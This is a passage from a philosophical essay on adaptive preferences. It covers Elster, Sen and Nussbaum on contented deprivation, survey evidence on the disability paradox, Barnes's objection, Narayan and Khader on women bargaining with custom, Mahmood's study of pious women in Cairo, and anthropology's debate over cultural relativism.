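In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster modeled the problem on a fable. A starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a vine, can't reach them, and decides that they are too green to eat. Elster called a preference *adaptive* if it changes in this way to fit what the person can get. He raised such preferences as a difficulty for utilitarians who want society to satisfy people's wants. By their reckoning, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are too green. But he thinks so only because he expects never to have any, so his opinion is a poor reason to exclude him.

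According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Elster meant only an unconscious process that spares people the discomfort of wanting what they can't have. Someone who tries a food and dislikes it has learned something and will probably go on disliking it, whereas the fox might want the grapes again as soon as he could reach them. Elster also excluded people who deliberately train themselves out of a desire. Under a test he proposed, necessity can't have shaped a person's want if she is free both to have the thing she wants and to go without it.

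Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, objects that this condemns too much. Children who wish they could fly like birds drop the idea and are probably better off for it, and she herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. These changes fit the fable well enough, but they don't need to be remedied. Elster opens his chapter with the prayer in which alcoholics ask for the serenity to accept what they can't change, and Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, argues that scaling down one's desires can be wise. So an observer who learns that someone's wants have shrunk to fit her circumstances doesn't yet know whether she is worse off for it. Nussbaum thinks the observer also needs a view about which goods people have a right to, and she counts adequate food among them but not being an opera star.

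### Contentment as evidence

The economist Amartya Sen worried more about people who never form a desire than about people who give one up. His best-known statistics, which Nussbaum retells, come from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In the survey, 45.6 per cent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows in India tend to have worse health and nutrition than most people.

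The example is persuasive partly because a doctor can check someone's health. A widow who calls herself well when she is ill is mistaken about a fact, and an observer can correct her without disputing her values. But Nussbaum gives no medical results for these widows, and some may just have been unwilling to complain to an official.

She adds cases from her own conversations in India. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme arrived, they apparently were not angry about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Another woman, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work. Her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She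 did not see any of this as wrong, just as the way things were. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She always thought the beatings were bad, but believed they were something women had to put up with. She eventually left him, and now helps other women report violence to the police.

A woman may be content because her life is good or because she has never expected anything better, and an observer who knows only that she is content can't tell which. If a government relied on people's satisfaction to decide where to send help, it would overlook those who had adapted most. It might well attend to the rich instead, because people used to being pampered complain when the pampering stops, as Nussbaum remarks. It could even raise satisfaction by lowering expectations. Mill thought something like this had already happened in marriage. He wrote that men wanted willing servants rather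 than forced ones, and had used the whole force of education to get them.

An observer can't reasonably distrust every value that comes from a person's culture, though. Richard Brandt, whose theory of rational desire Griffin criticised, wanted to discard aversions that people learn from their culture rather than from experience, such as a horror of collecting garbage or of marrying someone of another race. Nussbaum replies that children also have to learn from their culture to hate cruelty and to care about the poor. If coming from a culture discredits a value, it discredits these values too, and most of what the observer believes.

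Nussbaum therefore judges such lives mainly by an external standard, her list of capabilities, but she gives people's desires a supporting role. She thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the improvements and would not go back. Their opinion is better evidence than Mary's preference for whichever health plan she already has, because they have lived both ways. It is still not ideal evidence, because when Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered, as if in chorus, "We are cleaner now", and they may have been repeating to a foreign visitor what the programme taught them. But most people would believe that clean water was good for the women even without their testimony.

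Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks that critics such as Nussbaum have misunderstood what a preference is. If Jayamma would take equal pay when someone offered it, she prefers equal pay, even though she is silent about earning less than the men. A theory based on preferences therefore already implies that she is badly off without equal pay. This argument works well for people who put up with bad conditions because they have no better option. It is harder to apply to someone who has never thought of the alternative, because the observer has to guess what she would say if she did.

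### The disability paradox

Disability is a harder case for Nussbaum than deprivation such as malnutrition, because hardly anyone defends malnutrition but many disabled people deny that they are deprived. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54.3 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outsiders would have thought their daily lives undesirable. They concluded that quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit and on a person's relationships. Outsiders may misjudge it because they see mainly the body.

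Doctors are among those outsiders. *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* (2025) cites a survey in which 82.4 per cent of 714 American physicians said people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. It contrasts this with many studies in which disabled people rate their lives about as highly as everyone else does, or only slightly lower. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* (2025) warns that clinicians who judge a patient's quality of life without asking what gives her pleasure or purpose may clash with her or her family over treatment.

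Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, reports that 86 per cent of people paralysed, like Mr R., by an injury high in the spine rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17 per cent of emergency staff expected that they would rate their own lives that way if they had the same injury. Gill helped the campaign group Not Dead Yet compile these figures to argue against assisted suicide, so they are selective. They also leave out people who were unwilling to talk to researchers and people who had died, including any who had asked to. The intern could fairly tell Mr R. that most people in his position come to think their lives worth living, but not that he would.

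Health economists have measured the gap with larger samples. They ask members of the public to value a description of a health problem, and ask patients with that problem to rate their own health. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* compares the two for 5,037 people with chronic back pain. The patients' ratings were 0.069 higher on a scale where full health scores 1. This gap is far smaller than Gill's, though back pain is also a less frightening prospect than paralysis. The gap varied with patients' age, education and social support, but not with how much pain they had.

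*Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* describes an earlier analysis of many studies, in which patients and the public gave almost identical values when both rated imaginary conditions. Patients therefore don't seem to be more cheerful about illness in general. They gave higher values when they rated their own state and the public rated a description of one. This suggests that the two groups care about much the same things, and that people who live with a condition know things about it that a description leaves out. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* adds that healthy people concentrate on what a disease takes away and forget everything it leaves unchanged, such as most of a person's friendships and tastes.

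Other explanations give less reason to trust the patients' ratings. Someone who has been very ill may start to use the scale differently, so that a seven after her illness describes a worse state than a seven before it. According to *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, people with experience of mental illness may rate it as worse than the public does, so outsiders evidently don't exaggerate the harm of every condition. Researchers have argued for decades over whose ratings should guide health spending. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of 82 articles, sorts the arguments into 16 themes in favour of patients' ratings and 19 in favour of the public's.

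*Disabled But Not Despairing* (The Dish, 2014) quotes the sociologist Tom Shakespeare on what may go on in the minds of disabled people who rate their lives highly. He calls it *adaptation* when someone finds another way to do what she always did, such as wheeling herself to a place instead of walking. *Coping* is when she lowers her expectations, so that a half-mile stroll contents her where it once took a ten-mile ramble, and *accommodation* is when she learns to value other things. Coping is the closest of the three to the fox and the grapes. In adaptation, the woman in the wheelchair still wants to get to the same places, so her values haven't changed. In accommodation, a man who takes up chess after he can no longer climb may have found a new pleasure without telling himself that climbing is dull.

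Recent studies suggest that the paradox is less general than its name implies. *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults* (2025) states that disabled people are significantly less happy and less satisfied with their lives than others, and describes the stigma and discrimination they face. In interviews for *Disability status and expectations of disability services among individuals with chronic diseases* (2026), most participants reported that disability had made their lives worse. Two of them said it no longer did, adding "maybe I've gotten used to it", a remark that could support both Sen's view and Shakespeare's. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (2024) notes that some people's well-being declines for years after they become disabled.

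In *Moving toward wellbeing* (2025), a study of Saudis with physical disabilities, about 45 per cent of participants rated their quality of life as good or very good, 30 per cent as moderate, and 25 per cent as poor or very poor. On average, they scored their relationships at 66 out of 100 and their environment at 46. If much of what makes these lives worse lies in the surroundings, an observer who correctly judges that a disabled person is badly off may still be wrong to blame her body.

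### Barnes's objection

Suppose a deaf or paralysed woman says she is glad to be as she is. An observer who thinks disability is bad for people can always answer that she has adapted. The philosopher Barnes (2009) objects to this answer in *Disability and adaptive preference*. Sen and Nussbaum call a preference adaptive only if it is for something worse than what the person could otherwise have had. So to call the woman's preference adaptive, the observer must already have decided that being disabled is worse than not being disabled, which she denies. The only reason he has given for doubting her is that he disagrees with her.

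Barnes compares his confidence to the common sense of other periods. In a passage quoted in Marsh's *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?* (2019), she points out that most people in the 1950s thought it obvious that being gay was less good than being straight. A gay man who said then that he was happy would have heard much the same reply as the disabled woman. According to Lim's *Review of Elizabeth Barnes’ The Minority Body*, Barnes thinks physical disability is one way of having an unusual body and doesn't in itself make a person worse off. She accepts that particular aspects of a disability can be bad, and would be bad even in a society that fully accommodated it.

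Her objection is strongest when the observer's only evidence of harm is his own horror of the condition. It is weaker against the claim that the village women in Andhra Pradesh had adapted, because malnutrition makes people ill and shortens their lives, whatever anyone thinks of it. Many disabilities fall between these cases. Some are painful or shorten life, and others are inconvenient mainly because of obstacles such as stairs.

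Marsh accepts that a disabled person is a good judge of whether she is happy, but thinks she is a weaker judge of whether she would have been better off without her disability. Someone blind from birth, for example, doesn't know what it is like to see. The distinction is sensible, but it weakens the doctor's position more than hers, since he has never been blind and knows less about how happy she is. People who became disabled as adults have lived both ways, so their opinions ought to count for more than hers or the doctor's, though they may misremember their earlier life or judge it by values they acquired later.

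### Women who bargain with custom

An observer who decides that a woman's culture has formed her preferences usually has a picture of her in mind. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, describes two pictures that often appear when Western feminists discuss women elsewhere. The "prisoner of patriarchy" hates her customs and obeys because men force her to. The "dupe of patriarchy" believes everything her culture has told her and would never think of objecting. Narayan thinks observers imagine the prisoner when they assume that other women feel exactly as they would, and the dupe when they assume that other women have nothing in common with them.

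Her counterexample is a group of women from the Pirzada families, who look after the shrine of a Sufi saint near Old Delhi. The anthropologist Patricia Jeffery studied them for *Frogs in a Well*, which The Daily Star's *Trapped in the darkness of purdah* reviews. The women live largely in seclusion and wear the burqa outdoors, but they are clearly not dupes. They grumble that the burqa makes them giddy in the heat, that they trip into drains, and that they look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has deprived them of schooling and kept them ignorant of their surroundings, and they call themselves frogs in a well.

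They aren't prisoners either. For many of them, the burqa is part of who they are and marks their modesty and their standing above other Muslim women. It also lets a woman in a hurry go out in her old housework clothes, or tell her husband she is going to the bazaar and go to the cinema instead, since he won't recognize her if he passes her in the street.

Narayan describes such a woman as choosing a *bundle* of things, some of which she wants and some of which she doesn't, without the power to separate them. This is a useful correction to revealed preference. An economist who saw her put on the burqa every morning could conclude that she prefers it to the consequences of going without, but not that she likes the heat or wants to be ignorant. Nor could a critic conclude that she has failed to notice its drawbacks. Everybody chooses bundles, but these women's is worse than most because they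 would lose their reputations if they went without the burqa.

Narayan also thinks people may see heavy pressure more clearly than light pressure. Some women she knew in India gave in to an arranged marriage with a realistic sense of what it would involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a contrasting American example of a college student who has good grades and many friends but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and spends a great deal of time and money on her hair and body. Nobody has threatened her, so she has less reason to suspect that her wish for that look isn't entirely her own.

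Narayan concludes that the state should treat a choice as autonomous if the chooser is a normal adult, without serious mental impairment, and nobody has literally coerced her. By that rule the state may not ban the veil. She asks readers to imagine police chasing women who wear make-up and manhandling them while they scrub their faces. The state may still give women more schooling and work, which lets them renegotiate the bundle. Deveaux observes that both sides in disputes over banning the veil appeal to autonomy. Those who want a ban require the content of a choice to be compatible with personal autonomy, while their opponents ask only that women be free to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a rule as undemanding as Narayan's overlooks what unequal customs do to people's capacity to choose. That objection is fair if the rule has to settle whose preferences are a good guide to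 their welfare, but Narayan offers it only to decide when officials may use force.

### Khader's test

The philosopher Serene Khader has tried to say when an outsider may question a person's preference without treating that person as a dupe. According to a review of her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she sets three conditions. The preference must conflict with basic flourishing, the person must have formed it in circumstances that are bad for flourishing, and the observer must have grounds to believe that the person might give it up if she examined it and lived in better circumstances.

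Khader's idea of flourishing is deliberately vague, and outsiders are meant to fill it in by talking with the people concerned. The requirement to flourish is still an external standard, but the requirement that the person might change her mind is closer to an internal one. Outsiders may therefore interfere only when a preference looks wrong by both standards. An aid worker in Andhra Pradesh would pass this test, but Marta's tutor would fail it, because Marta chose the monastery while at a good university with every opportunity.

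Khader also lists mistakes that outsiders make. They assume that a person making the best of a bad situation is getting what she wants, which is the mistake Baber identifies in discussing preferences. They mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. And they overlook trade-offs that circumstances have imposed. Khader's example is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV. A health worker may think she doesn't value her health or can't stand up for herself, but if she refuses, she may lose her income and her safety. The way to help her is to change the consequences of refusing.

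Khader argues that people with adaptive preferences think they deserve little in some parts of life but not others. Jayamma fits this well, since she put up with unfair wages but Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her bodily integrity. An outsider can begin a conversation with a woman by looking for the parts of life in which she already stands up for herself.

Khader also doesn't think that such people lack autonomy. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), she criticises theories that make good social conditions part of the definition of autonomy. She argues that if oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, and only autonomous choices deserve protection from paternalism, then the people others already push around most would have the least protection. The reviewer thinks she goes too far, because a claim that people's preferences aren't autonomous might be true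 even if telling them so is harmful. The reviewer also asks why anyone should call a preference adaptive when it is a rational response to bad options and only the options need changing.

The condition that someone *might* change her mind has the same weakness as Ben-Moshe's claim that a patient could come round in time, because a determined observer will always believe it. An aid agency can at least test whether people would change their minds by improving their conditions and seeing what they then want. Khader admits that some people will keep rejecting what she considers flourishing. Barnes's difficulty also arises again with disability, because observers' views on whether a deaf woman's wish to stay deaf conflicts with basic flourishing depend on whether they already think deafness does.

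People without philosophical training are often more willing than theorists to see a hard choice as free. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey experiment, described a woman who endures domestic violence. Participants often thought she had adapted to it, but tended to regard her attitude as rational, free and true to who she was. Their judgments did not depend on where the story was set. Some participants also tended to blame her, so seeing a choice as a woman's own does not always make an observer kinder to her.

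### The mosque movement in Cairo

Narayan and Khader suppose that women would renegotiate some of their customs if they could. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood worked with women who had instead chosen to become more devout. Her paper *Feminist Theory, Embodiment, and the Docile Agent* (2001) describes a movement in Cairo in which women met in mosques to teach one another scripture and to practise virtues such as modesty, patience and humility. The movement had grown as Egyptian women gained more education and paid work. Mahmood came to know four working women in their mid to late thirties who were especially pious. None came from a devout family, and some had fought their relatives to become devout.

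The fable of the fox and the grapes doesn't fit these women, because they had more choices than their mothers and took up a stricter life anyway, against family pressure. They had trained themselves to want most of what they wanted. One of them, Amal, was outspoken and confident, and used to think it hypocritical to act shy when she didn't feel shy. Then she read a verse in the Quran about a woman who walks shyly towards Moses. She concluded that shyness was a good deed, that she had to create it in herself by acting shy, and that in time it "imprints itself on your inside". Her friend Nama said the same of the veil. A woman is embarrassed by it at first, and people tell her that she looks old and will never marry, but eventually she feels uncomfortable without it.

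An observer could correctly call this habituation, but the women chose it for that purpose. Mahmood compares them to a pianist who submits to years of painful practice and to a teacher's authority because she wants to play well. The comparison is good but limited. A pianist obeys her teacher only about the piano and can give up lessons, whereas the women were learning habits for every part of life, within a tradition that Mahmood agrees gives men authority over women.

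Mahmood uses the women's example to criticise other scholars. Many had explained the return of the veil in Egypt by saying that it deters harassment on buses, saves money on clothes, or protests against Western values. Surprisingly few took seriously the reason many of the women gave, piety. Others looked for signs of resistance. Janice Boddy, who studied a healing cult among women in northern Sudan, suggested that they were using it, perhaps unconsciously, to limit men's domination. Mahmood doubts that everyone wants to be free of such domination, and thinks scholars who assume so will find a secret wish for freedom wherever they look. The participants who thought a stranger's true self shared their politics made a similar assumption.

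In *The Muslim woman*, Abu-Lughod makes a related criticism of Western feminists who assume that a person's desires must conflict with her society's expectations. Elsewhere she writes of "differently structured desires" and argues that outsiders should work with Muslim women to change their situations instead of trying to save them.

Amal's case is enough to refute the claim that all women want to resist male authority. Her account also lets a secular reader follow, step by step, how a confident woman could want to become shy, which a questionnaire would probably not have uncovered. It doesn't show how many Egyptian women agreed with her. Mahmood chose these four women because they were virtuosos, and women who came to the mosque for company, or to please a husband, might have told her something else. Nussbaum likewise chose women whose stories bore on her argument. A reader can also understand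 Amal perfectly and still think shyness isn't worth the effort. Mahmood herself says that explaining how a way of life fits together does not justify it.

### Refusing to judge

Some anthropologists once went further and concluded from the variety of human values that outsiders should not judge at all. The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) warned against the declaration of human rights that the United Nations was then preparing. Melville Herskovits wrote the statement, and the association now describes it as his personal work, although it appeared under the executive board's name.

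Herskovits argued that people become who they are through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures. He added that science had found no way to rank cultures, and that standards of right and wrong are relative to the culture they come from. He concluded that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". He had good reason to worry about ranking cultures, because Europeans and Americans had long told colonised peoples that their customs were inferior, and had used that claim to justify taking their land and labour.

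Another anthropologist, Julian Steward, replied at once. He doubted that his colleagues meant to approve of caste in India or racial segregation in the United States. He pointed out that young Germans had realised their personalities through the Nazi youth movement. Herskovits had allowed for such cases by writing that a people's "underlying cultural values" could restrain a government that oppressed its citizens or attacked its neighbours. Steward called this a breach in the dyke, since anyone who uses some of a culture's values to condemn its other values is judging. He also noticed that the call for tolerance was itself a value judgment, made by people who said that science could not support such judgments.

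Herskovits tells outsiders to replace their own values with those of the person's society. She may not share those values, so the standard is less internal than it seems. The doctor who transfused the Jehovah's Witness also went by the standards of his patient's society. In Cairo, some of the women's relatives opposed their piety and officials distrusted the movement, so an observer who wanted to respect Egyptian culture would first have had to decide which Egyptians to listen to.

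The American Anthropological Association later changed its position. In 1999 its members voted for a declaration that commits it to protest when any society denies anyone, inside or outside that society, the chance to realise their humanity. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) confirms this commitment and adds that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of human rights on another. The two commitments can conflict, and anthropologists have to decide case by case which one applies.

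That is not very hard in Vasanti's case. She disliked the beatings before any outsider told her to, and she now spends much of her time pushing the police to act against other violent husbands. An observer who declined to judge her marriage out of respect for her culture would have been accepting her husband's account of that culture.
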